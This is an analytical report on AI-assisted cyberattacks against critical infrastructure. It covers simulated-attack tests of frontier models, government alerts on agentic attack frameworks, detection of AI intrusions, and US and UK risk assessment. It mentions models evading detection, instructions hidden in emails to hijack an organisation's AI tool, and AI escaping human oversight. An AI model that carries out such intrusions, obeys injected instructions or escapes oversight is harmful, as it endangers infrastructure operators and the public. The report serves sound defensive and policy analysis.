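The doubling time is more useful to an operator for deciding how often to review its plans than for predicting when an attack will happen. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. If an operator updates its risk assessment every three years, more than seven doublings would occur between updates.

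### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. In April 2026 AISI said it would develop ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automated security controls but no team watching the network and responding. The result therefore does not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access for long. The range also has no cloud systems or real users and is smaller than most company networks, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search.

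In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. This is only one comparison between two models. If the pattern holds, models are improving faster at breaking into systems than at hiding, and monitoring is becoming more valuable, provided someone responds to the alarms.

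Unusual equipment is harder to represent in a test. A plant may contain controllers from several manufacturers and decades, with settings that only a few engineers understand. A model that mostly repeats familiar methods should struggle with them. In Zero Energy, AISI saw models run experiments and build their own tools, which makes unusual equipment look like a less dependable protection. But Zero Energy is an office network, so it doesn't show whether models could do the same with plant equipment.

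Physical safety systems may also stop an attack that has compromised the computers. A relief valve can open at a set pressure whatever the controller commands, and a separate shutdown system can stop a turbine that spins too fast. Staff may also be able to run pumps by hand. A model that completes a simulated attack on a control system may therefore still be unable to destroy real equipment. But an attacker can interrupt a service without destroying anything or even reaching the controllers, as happened in the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

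These omissions mostly make the simulations easier than real attacks, but the limits on computing and AISI's simple software for running the models reduce what the models achieve. AISI calls its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do on that network, but it would be misleading about the danger to a particular power station, where defenders and safety systems could make an attack much harder.

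### The NCSC's "major step change"

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with its post on a "major step change" in AI's offensive capability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC did not treat the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The agency did think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards. "Possible – perhaps likely" does not match any single term on the NCSC's probability scale, so a reader cannot turn it into a percentage. The agency also said that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

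The post tells organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It then sets three priorities:

- Remove internet access from anything that does not need it. Patch what remains within hours rather than days, monitor it continuously, and be able to isolate and recover it.
- Replace or disconnect any internet-facing legacy system that the organisation cannot scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that an attacker may already control it.
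- Strengthen the rest of the network with better login protection, tested backups and rehearsed incident response, and remove unsupported software.

The NCSC asks for patching within hours for systems at the internet-connected edge of a network, though this would be impossible for most plant controllers. At a waterworks, one such system could be the gateway engineers use to log in from home, which can usually be updated without stopping a pump.

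The models in Zero Energy began with access to internal systems, so the test bears more on the third priority than on the first and does not directly support the order of the priorities. The NCSC still has good reason to put the edge first, because its own incident figures show that attackers often enter through public-facing applications and remote-access services. But the test gives operators no reason to neglect what happens after an intruder gets in.

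The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable capability during 2027. This fits AISI's finding that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models. If the shorter gap holds, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, between March and June 2027. ENISA estimates a gap of nine to twelve months, which would move the date to between August and November. Safeguards would offer much less protection once open-weight models catch up.

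### Was the earlier alarm justified?

Mythos Preview had caused similar alarm in the spring, and some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*

Epoch found a large, real improvement in writing exploits, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and well beyond GPT-5.5. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Organisations with early access to Mythos had reported many new flaws, but spending on the search had also surged. More searching would probably find more flaws even with the same model, so the total does not show how much of the increase came from a better one.

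The lack of a catastrophe since GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence that the alarm was unwarranted, because safeguards may have held some attackers back and criminals need time to build a new model into their operations. Epoch's distinction between finding and exploiting flaws is more useful to infrastructure operators. For legacy controllers with publicly known flaws, writing exploits matters more than finding flaws, and Epoch found the clear improvement in exploit writing.

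## What agencies report from real AI-assisted attacks

In autumn 2026, agencies in the US, UK and Canada began reporting that attackers were using AI agents against real organisations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, covers the widest range of American victims. CISA says it has "observed and responded to numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It does not name the victims or say how many there were. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been breached.

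### The attackers' tools

An agentic offensive framework is software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. An ordinary hacking tool does one job, such as scanning a network, and a person reads the result and decides what to try next. In an agentic framework, a language model does much of that work, so a small group can attack many organisations at once.

Some of these frameworks began as tools for penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The one that appears most often in the alerts is ARTEX, which a developer published in July 2026. The developer said it was for authorised tests and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, according to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). By then people had copied it more than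 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026).

ARTEX relies on AI models from other developers. The FBI says attackers mostly choose Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek, although ARTEX also works with American ones. These are not the models that solved AISI's hardest test. The autumn attacks are therefore evidence of what cheap models can do against ordinary security, and stronger models could do more.

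### More speed, same methods

The frameworks let attackers work faster, go after more organisations and try more ways into each one. CISA says they do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws attackers target. For example, a power company may have a forgotten supplier login page that no human gang would bother with, but an agent can try it with little effort. The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at exploiting such neglected systems.

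There is at least one possible exception. Greig reports that, according to Amazon, Chinese hackers used a framework called Cairn to find a previously unknown flaw while breaching several universities in Asia. One alleged case does not overturn CISA's description of the incidents it handled. But in AISI's tests, newer models were already doing original security research, so "no new techniques" may no longer be accurate by next autumn.

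CISA asks organisations to do the following:

- Reduce exposure. Take systems off the internet where possible and patch the riskiest flaws first, using the method in CISA's patching directive for federal agencies. Use login checks that resist phishing, limit what each account can do, and divide networks so that an intruder cannot move freely.
- Improve detection. Store activity logs on a separate, protected system, and watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.
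- Prepare to respond. Rehearse for attacks by AI agents, decide who may carry out pre-approved steps to contain them, and practise preserving evidence.

Much of this repeats what the Five Eyes agencies asked for in June. The advice on bursts of activity is more specific to AI agents, which can make far more attempts per minute than a person typing commands.

### What the other alerts add

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), published on 25 October, describes how Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft identifies as Chinese, used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. In some cases, the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to cloud systems in less than three hours. The FBI gives the same figure in its notice of 13 November. Both agencies cite other sources for the figure, so they may be describing the same few intrusions, and neither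 gives a typical time.

The Canadian agency also says that attacks are not yet fully autonomous, because people still choose the targets, set the goals and oversee the work. In its 21 November advisory, the agency reported that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations for several months. It did not attribute this activity to anyone, and it warned that being a target does not mean an attacker got in. Nine days later, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) confirmed unauthorised activity inside government networks. The government said only that this "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools.

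The FBI's November notice gives more detail about victims. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The notice also describes an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service that "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants" (separate customer accounts). But a reprint six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), refers only to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts, which is a much weaker claim because any number of the attempts may have failed.

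*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November, reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency also said that AI was reducing attackers' costs, largely because the frameworks they use are widely available and can be combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave intruders a foothold for later use (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The NCSC thinks good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it saw.

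The FBI and the NCSC seem to disagree about how much the tools help. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks, while the NCSC says the programs the agents use give a typical attacker nothing new. Both can be right if the FBI means novices and the NCSC means people who already know how to hack.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general. According to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), attackers have run such campaigns since at least October "across multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". The FBI did not name the other sectors, and Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that it also did not identify the attackers or the agencies they targeted. The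 attacks probably began before October, because the November notice dates ARTEX attacks to August. That notice lists ten affected sectors, including energy, healthcare and telecommunications.

| Warning | Start of the activity | Reported targets |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 21 November | "Several months" earlier | Canadian organisations in multiple sectors |
| FBI, 13 November | At least August | Ten sectors worldwide |
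| NCSC, 24 November | Rise since September | Organisations in multiple sectors |
| CISA, 30 November | Not stated | Federal, state and local bodies; infrastructure organisations |
| FBI, 5 December | At least October | Multiple infrastructure sectors worldwide |

None of the agencies says how many confirmed intrusions it has seen. The agencies share information, so their five warnings are not independent evidence. The Canadian agency contributed to CISA's alert, for example, and CISA refers readers to the British, Canadian and FBI warnings.

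Their advice differs most on containment. CISA wants authorised people to carry out steps approved and tested in advance. The FBI wants the most urgent steps, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards. Automation makes sense in an office if an intrusion may take less than three hours. In a plant, automatic isolation could cut engineers off from the equipment they control. Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos said in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) that someone at a small water utility may get the alert at 2 a.m. and have to work out what they can disconnect without stopping the supply. Such a utility could automate containment in its office network and leave decisions about controllers to people who know the plant.

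The FBI's December warning also covers attacks on an organisation's own AI. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or invoice that an AI tool will read. The FBI therefore wants a person to approve any payment, or any change to records or settings, that such a tool proposes.

### The August warning about plant controllers

The autumn alerts mostly concern websites, cloud services and office networks. An earlier American warning was about operational technology. The NSA (2026) announced it on 19 August, joined by CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency.

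*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, reports that attackers were searching for poorly protected Siemens controllers in the US. They used AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The most targeted sectors were critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies did not name the attackers.

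The agencies report no disruption to physical operations. They describe the activity as reconnaissance and capability development, and list stopped processes, safety incidents and damaged equipment only as possible consequences. They say attackers performed "read/write operations" on controllers' memory, which could include changing it, but elsewhere they describe writing as something the attackers were preparing to do. It is therefore unclear whether anyone altered a controller in a working plant.

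The targets included safety controllers, so an attacker may also be able to reach the shutdown systems that would otherwise limit the damage.

The main text of the advisory does not explain how the agencies know that AI produced the scripts. The scripts relied on public information and freely available software for communicating with Siemens controllers, so a competent programmer could also have written them. The agencies may have recovered telltale files, obtained records from an AI company or used secret intelligence. Operators can defend against the scripts in the same way whoever wrote them, by finding every controller, taking it off the internet, patching it where possible and setting a password. But the missing explanation is a serious gap for anyone trying to measure AI's contribution to attacks.

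Other accounts made the campaign sound worse. The headline of TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes attacks on infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", although the advisory's main text does not say how many sites the attackers targeted. The Canadian agency later wrote that the campaign "affected" the six sectors, whereas the American agencies had written "targeted". TechRadar also describes a separate July attack on the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. That attack showed signs of Iranian involvement, but TechRadar does not attribute it to AI.

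### What the available figures count

Several large figures have circulated alongside these warnings, but none is a count of confirmed AI attacks.

One is Horne's June figure of 200 infrastructure-related incidents the NCSC had managed. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives the period as January to May 2026, but RUSI gives it as the year to May. At the five-month rate, the NCSC would manage 480 such incidents in a year, more than the 337 cases of every kind in which it gave support in the year to August. RUSI's longer period is easier to reconcile with that total, unless the NCSC counts "managed" incidents differently.

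Computer Weekly's headline attributes all 200 incidents to hostile states. Horne separately estimated that states were behind about three-quarters of such attacks over the past year, which would mean about 150 of the 200 if that share applied to them. Neither figure measures how often the attackers used AI.

Reports rose more steeply in Japan. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, up from fewer than seven. Observers suspect that attackers used AI in many of these cases, and the timing fits the spread of ARTEX. But the total does not separate AI-assisted breaches from others, and a single breach at a shared supplier could lead many of its customers to file reports.

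Greig reports that security firms that help victims told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than last year. This supports the impression of a real increase, but the figure again covers breaches of all kinds, not only AI-assisted ones.

Another approach is to count the attackers' tools. The FBI says that by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 from 1 June to 24 November, about 90% of them first seen after the developer withdrew the program. The larger figure includes every console seen over almost six months, so the difference does not mean that use grew fivefold in three weeks. Some consoles also belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Still, the new consoles are good evidence that withdrawing the program did not stop its spread.

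### How investigators recognise AI

The simplest clue is the word "artex", which the FBI says some ARTEX attacks leave in file names or in the text that a program sends to identify itself to a website. Attackers can remove or fake such labels, so a missing label proves little. Internet addresses are also unreliable, since a cloud company may later assign the same address to an innocent customer.

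Behaviour is harder to disguise. The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords as signs of AI use. Speed alone is weak evidence because hackers used automated scripts long before language models. An intruder that repeatedly reads unfamiliar error messages and changes its approach within seconds looks much more like an AI agent, although a skilled person with well-prepared scripts could leave some of the same traces.

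Evidence from the attackers' own servers is stronger, because it can show which framework they ran and sometimes which model. The Canadian agency has used such evidence to compare tools. Of the servers it linked to AI-enabled attack tools worldwide, about 46% were associated with ARTEX, 28% with CyberStrikeAI and 14% with PentAGI. These figures don't measure how many organisations were attacked with each tool, because some servers may be much more active than others.

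Some uses of AI, such as having a chatbot write a script, may leave no trace in the victim's systems. The AI company might have a record of the conversation, but not if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer. "AI-assisted attack" can also mean anything from help with a few lines of code to an agent that carries out most of an intrusion, so two agencies could count the same incidents and reach very different totals.

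Better detection can also look like a rise in attacks. Suppose AI agents take part in 40 intrusions every month. If investigators recognise ten of them in September and 30 in November, after the FBI has told them what to look for, the recorded number triples although the actual number hasn't changed. As attackers' tools improve, it becomes more likely that recorded cases will fall while real ones rise. The NCSC and the Canadian agency both say current attacks are noisy enough to detect, but the Canadian agency expects them to become less visible.

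The warnings, the Japanese reports and the security firms' workload all suggest a real increase this autumn, but they don't show how large it is. To measure it, agencies would have to publish how many intrusions they examined each month, how many showed strong evidence of AI, and what they counted as strong evidence. Even those figures would cover only the intrusions that victims noticed and reported, and reporting rules differ between countries.

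## How AI risk is assessed by sector and in national risk registers

To decide how much to spend on preventing AI-assisted attacks rather than on flood defences, a government needs to estimate how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do. Counts of past attacks are not enough to make that decision. The US tried to assess AI risks sector by sector in the winter of 2023–24, while Britain includes AI in a wider assessment of national dangers.

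### The American sector assessments

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It required the sector risk management agencies to assess how AI could endanger their sectors, identify ways of reducing the danger, and report to DHS by 29 January 2024 and every year after that. The nine agencies wrote 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for the elections subsector.

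CISA sent agencies a common template in late 2023, partway through the 90 days. It had sections for the agency's method, the sector's uses of AI, the risks and possible remedies. It also included the three categories of risk that DHS later used in its April 2024 guidelines. With a shared format, DHS could compare the assessments and look for risks that cross sectors, such as the failure of a cloud service that both banks and hospitals use.

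The agencies submitted all 17 assessments, and DHS found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in them. According to GAO, the agencies reported that their sectors had mostly adopted AI for work that was already partly automated. Like the NCSC in its forecasts, the agencies expected adversaries to use AI to extend and improve existing methods of attack.

### What the auditors found

GAO audited the assessments during 2024 and published its findings that December. It took six criteria from federal guidance on risk and checked them with experts, including some at DHS. GAO rated an assessment as fully meeting a criterion if it covered every element, and as partly meeting it if it covered only some.

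| GAO's criterion | Fully met | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly met it |
| Identify the sector's uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify the potential risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partly met it, 1 did not meet it |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | All 17 |
| Identify remedies | 16 | 1 did not meet it |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 | 7 partly met it, 10 did not meet it |

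Every agency's assessment failed the same three of the six criteria. The agencies all described how their sector used AI, and nearly all listed remedies. One assessment proposed testing AI systems, keeping fail-safe backups and adding a kill switch for any AI system that an attacker had compromised.

The assessments were much weaker on how serious each risk was. Most covered threats, vulnerabilities and possible impact, but only one covered likelihood, and none included a measure of risk that combined the probability of an event with the size of its harm. This also made it harder to match remedies to risks, since an agency that does not know which risks are large has little basis for deciding which remedies matter most. One assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable without naming any of them.

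The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the rapid change in how their sectors used AI, and a lack of data. GAO also blamed the original template, which did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or how to match remedies to risks. Most agencies said they had followed it. Much of the fault therefore lies with the template, although the agencies could have consulted a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that had explained risk in terms of likelihood and impact since 2012.

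CISA officials told GAO that they had concentrated on finding uses of AI and then on the risks tied to those uses. This approach makes sense for a grid company's forecasting model, but it can easily understate the danger of outsiders attacking with AI. A waterworks with no AI of its own has no uses to list, yet an outsider's AI agent can still attack it. The template did have a category for attacks using AI, so the agencies did not ignore this danger.

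GAO did not say which sector each finding concerned, because the assessments may contain sensitive information. A water company therefore cannot tell from the audit whether its sector's assessment was one of the better ones.

### Why a list of risks is not enough

An invented example shows what the missing numbers would have added. Suppose a power company faces two dangers from AI. About once every two years, criminals use AI-written messages to trick its staff into paying false invoices, which costs $2 million each time. An AI-assisted attack could also black out a region, perhaps once a century, at a cost of $500 million. The expected yearly loss from each danger is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the loss per event.

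| Invented event | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written fraud | 0.5 | $2 million | $1 million |
| Regional outage | 0.01 | $500 million | $5 million |

The outage would do 250 times as much damage as the fraud, but the fraud happens 50 times as often, so the outage is five times as important when both are counted. A manager who knew only how often each happens would put the fraud first. Most of the sector assessments gave readers only the damage, which would make the outage seem 250 times as important and always puts the most damaging scenario first, however improbable it is.

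The probability only needs to be precise enough to rank the two risks. In this example, their expected losses are equal if the outage happens once in 500 years (0.002 × $500 million = $1 million). An analyst who cannot decide between once in 50 years and once in 200 can still say that the outage matters more. If the plausible range runs from once in 50 years to once in 5,000, the analyst cannot rank the two and should say so.

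Expected loss doesn't capture everything that matters. If a $500 million loss would bankrupt a company, the company may sensibly pay more than the expected loss of $5 million a year to avoid that risk. The calculation also leaves out deaths unless someone puts a price on them, and a made-up probability can make a weak judgement look precise. These are reasons to publish ranges and explain the assumptions behind them, but they don't justify leaving out likelihood altogether.

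### Probabilities that change within months

Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of river records, but there is no comparable record for AI. CISA officials told GAO that historical data was limited and might remain so because the technology was still emerging. The incident reports of autumn 2026 do not supply the missing data, since they rarely separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

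Even a good record would go out of date quickly. The yearly number of successful attacks is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, and AI can raise both. In the invented example, the 0.01 outages a year could come from ten serious attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success. If nothing changed at the power company, but cheap AI agents increased the attempts to 100 a year and better models doubled the chance of success, the figure would rise to 0.2 outages a year. The expected loss would rise from $5 million to $100 million a year.

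Tests of frontier models help estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, but not how many people will attempt one or whom they will target. When a member of Parliament asked whether the British government's risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, Narayan, the AI minister, cited AISI's work in a written answer in March 2026. The institute's measurements are valuable, but no accepted formula converts a model's time horizon into the yearly probability of a blackout.

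Unlike floods, attackers also adapt to defences. If large power companies improve their security, criminals may target small ones instead, so a probability that was right for the whole sector can become too high for large companies and too low for small ones.

Without a record of past events, governments have to rely on expert judgement. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. The survey shows that people outside AI companies and campaign groups are also worried. The answers are weak evidence about the actual probability, because there are no past cases to check them against and many respondents may have been influenced by the same news and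 briefings.

Expert estimates are more useful when they have a deadline and describe an event that an observer could recognise. Agencies also need to record what would make an estimate out of date. For instance, an agency could note that its estimate for attacks on waterworks assumes no open-weight model can complete AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. It would then redo the estimate when such a model appeared, instead of waiting for the next annual review.

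### After the 2023 order

CISA improved the template in August 2024, before GAO published its audit. The new version had places for specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, let agencies express risks as percentages or rankings, and matched remedies to uses of AI. But GAO found it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. DHS agreed to fix this and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025.

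The agencies were due to submit their second round of assessments by the end of January 2025. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January, according to the Congressional Research Service. This ended the requirement for annual AI assessments 11 days before the deadline. It is unclear whether the agencies finished the second round anyway, and GAO does not mention one in its February 2026 update on the recommendation. A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors. They may cover AI in those assessments, but the law does not require a separate one for AI.

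GAO still listed its recommendation as open in February 2026. DHS told the auditors that it had paused work under President Biden's April 2024 infrastructure memorandum because of another Trump order, signed in March 2025. It did not expect final guidance for the agencies until June 2026, and said the agencies would then need more time to plan and act. The new estimated completion date for GAO's recommendation is 31 March 2027, two years later than DHS first promised. By then the only assessments known to exist will be more than three years old, and they were written before any model completed AISI's simulated attacks.

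The March 2025 order covers preparedness in general. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) describes a move from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one. An all-hazards planner prepares for consequences that many events share. For example, a hospital can justify buying a backup generator without knowing whether a storm or a hacker is more likely to cut the power. A risk-informed planner puts money where the expected harm is greatest, and therefore depends more on estimates of probability. Yet DHS delayed guidance that would have helped agencies make those estimates, citing the review that followed this order.

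The order also called for a US National Risk Register within 240 days, or by mid-November 2025. The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published seven months after that deadline, still describes "implementation" of the register as a step that will support the strategy. The White House may have finished a version for internal use by then, but the register was evidently not yet guiding policy as the order intended.

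Under the strategy, officials should quantify risk using "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This could keep them from spending heavily on far-fetched disasters, but it could also lead them to dismiss an AI-assisted blackout because none has happened. A rare outage can matter more than frequent fraud, as the invented example shows. An event without precedent can still be realistic if each step towards it has been demonstrated in a test or an earlier attack.

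Congress also has to decide how much of this work should remain national. The Congressional Research Service describes a choice between rebuilding a national partnership for managing infrastructure risk and transferring core functions to the states, which would probably produce more varied and local systems. States know their own dams and pipelines well, but the same AI agent can attack utilities in every state, and risk estimates made with 50 different methods would be hard to combine.

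### Britain's risk register

For years, Britain has published a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, published on 14 July 2026, contains 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. For each one, a government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes, and scores its likelihood and impact. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, review the results.

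The likelihood score runs from 1, for a chance below 0.2%, to 5, for a chance above 25%. The impact score runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and covers seven kinds of harm, including effects on human welfare, essential services and the economy. These scores give officials estimates of both likelihood and impact, which the American assessments lacked, although only in broad bands.

The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register has new entries for cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. In the water scenario, attackers get into a company's operational technology and install destructive malware, so staff can no longer monitor or control the equipment. Recovery could take several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that all three attacks have a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate"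 impact, which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

These scores are easy to misread. The magazine describes a 5–25% chance as "highly unlikely", while the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) labels the same band "High" when it discusses pandemics. "High" makes sense for a disaster of that size, but a reader who saw only the label could think a pandemic was likely.

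The register also gives the chance of a malicious event over two years, because such threats change quickly, but the chance of an accident or natural hazard over five. The chart therefore does not show that a cyberattack is more likely in a given year than a pandemic with the same likelihood score. If the yearly chance is constant, 5–25% over two years is about 2.5–13% a year, while 5–25% over five years is about 1–6%, so the cyberattack is roughly two and a half times as likely in any one year.

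The water attack's 5–25% likelihood is also consistent with the NCSC's "highly likely" forecast of November, which covers ransomware at any infrastructure operator. The register's scenario is narrower, requiring attackers to take control of a water company's equipment from its staff.

### Where AI appears in the British system

The register doesn't give AI its own likelihood or impact score. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem, like climate change, that gradually does damage and makes sudden emergencies worse. When departments update the register, they have to show how chronic risks affect each emergency scenario. For cyberattacks, according to the guide, AI can automate the launch of an attack, make it faster and more efficient, and lower the barrier for new attackers.

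The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers AI and 25 other long-term risks. The government did not use its usual scoring because it considered probabilities less effective for lasting problems that affect many systems at once. Instead, it reviewed the evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks might interact. The AI entry links AI to cyberattacks, fraud, organised crime, disinformation and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, among other dangers.

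This method is good at revealing connections between risks. In one suggested scenario, AI-designed ransomware leads firms to look for more cybersecurity staff, but they cannot find them because skilled workers are scarce. But because the analysis does not score risks, an official cannot use it to decide whether to spend more on countering AI-assisted attacks on water than on countering AI-assisted fraud. It may also become outdated quickly. According to the analysis, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, yet the government promises a new edition only before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

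It is hard to say how much AI influenced the 2026 register. In *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the Cabinet Office wrote that the new cyber risks came "amid" a rapid increase in AI's sophistication and spread. But the guide attributes the water entry to lessons from reported cyberattacks on the sector, which may not have involved AI. It gives no figure for how much AI raised any score.

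In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in writing that these scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The House of Lords Library describes both the likelihood and the impact of this risk as uncertain. Several risks that the national register does score could also be described this way, so uncertainty alone does not explain why loss of control is in a separate register.

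### Ireland, Australia and Canada

The EU leaves much of national risk assessment to member states. In the foreword to the *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) from Ireland's NCSC, the justice minister lists emerging technologies, geopolitics and supply chains as influences on the risks to Irish infrastructure. In the minister's description, as in the British register, new technology is a cause of other risks. An annex to the assessment examines risk sector by sector.

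Australia expects operators to do much of the risk assessment themselves. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, part of the Department of Home Affairs, publishes risk assessment advice for individual sectors. In its advice for the data storage and processing sector, the centre asks companies to identify their critical assets, the services they depend on and the customers who depend on them. It notes that every other sector relies on data storage and processing. Identifying these dependencies is useful for assessing AI risk too, since an attack on a data centre could interrupt hospitals and banks even if their own security was good.

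Some Australian researchers have treated AI as a separate hazard. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* describes an assessment in which experts rated all the AI risks above terrorist attacks on public transport and concerns about fuel security, and rated some as comparable to attacks on critical infrastructure. Between 78% and 93% of the experts, depending on the risk, considered current government measures inadequate. People who specialise in AI risk may rate it more highly than other security experts would, so the choice of panel matters a great deal.

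The Strategist also argues that Australia has a regulator for AI in medical devices and another for AI in aircraft, but nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. A model that can write exploits for hospital equipment, airport systems and water controllers does not fit within any one regulator's field.

Canada has no close equivalent to Britain's scored register for AI-assisted attacks. Its first National Risk Profile, published in 2023, focused on natural hazards such as earthquakes, wildfires and floods. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security assesses cyber threats separately, which makes it difficult to compare the risk of a cyberattack on the grid with the risk of a wildfire that damages the same power lines.

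### A separate hazard or a multiplier

Emergency planners have good reason to treat AI as something that makes other hazards worse. People without water need tankers and bottled water whether an AI agent or a human hacker stopped the pumps, so the same plan works for both. The approach also fits most of the evidence so far. In *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, the UK Government judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones by 2025. The agencies described the autumn 2026 attacks as using familiar methods at greater speed, which suggests that this was still mostly true a year later.

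But a register built this way can hide how many risks share a cause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that serious attacks on water, data centres and police systems each have a 10% chance of happening within two years. If the attacks are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all depend entirely on whether criminals obtain one powerful AI tool, the chance of all three could be as high as 10%. The register would show 10% for each attack in both cases, but the government would need far more emergency staff in the second.

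Treating AI as a multiplier of existing risks also leaves out harms that don't fit any of those risks. AI-assisted fraud fits under fraud, but an AI agent that causes damage without a human attacker is neither a conventional cyberattack nor an ordinary equipment failure. Unless someone writes a scenario for it in the national register, no department has to score it or plan for it.

Listing AI as a separate hazard makes someone responsible for the problem and makes it harder to overlook. But analysts may count the same event twice, since an AI-assisted ransomware attack is both an AI risk and a cyber risk. Officials may also look for special AI remedies when the operator mainly needs to take an old login page off the internet. A single score for AI would also combine frequent small frauds with rare disasters. Britain's register has had a similar problem with cyber risks. The Cabinet Office's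 *Cyber attack* entry for telecommunications explains that the main chart shows an average of several attacks on infrastructure, so readers cannot see which attack is worst.

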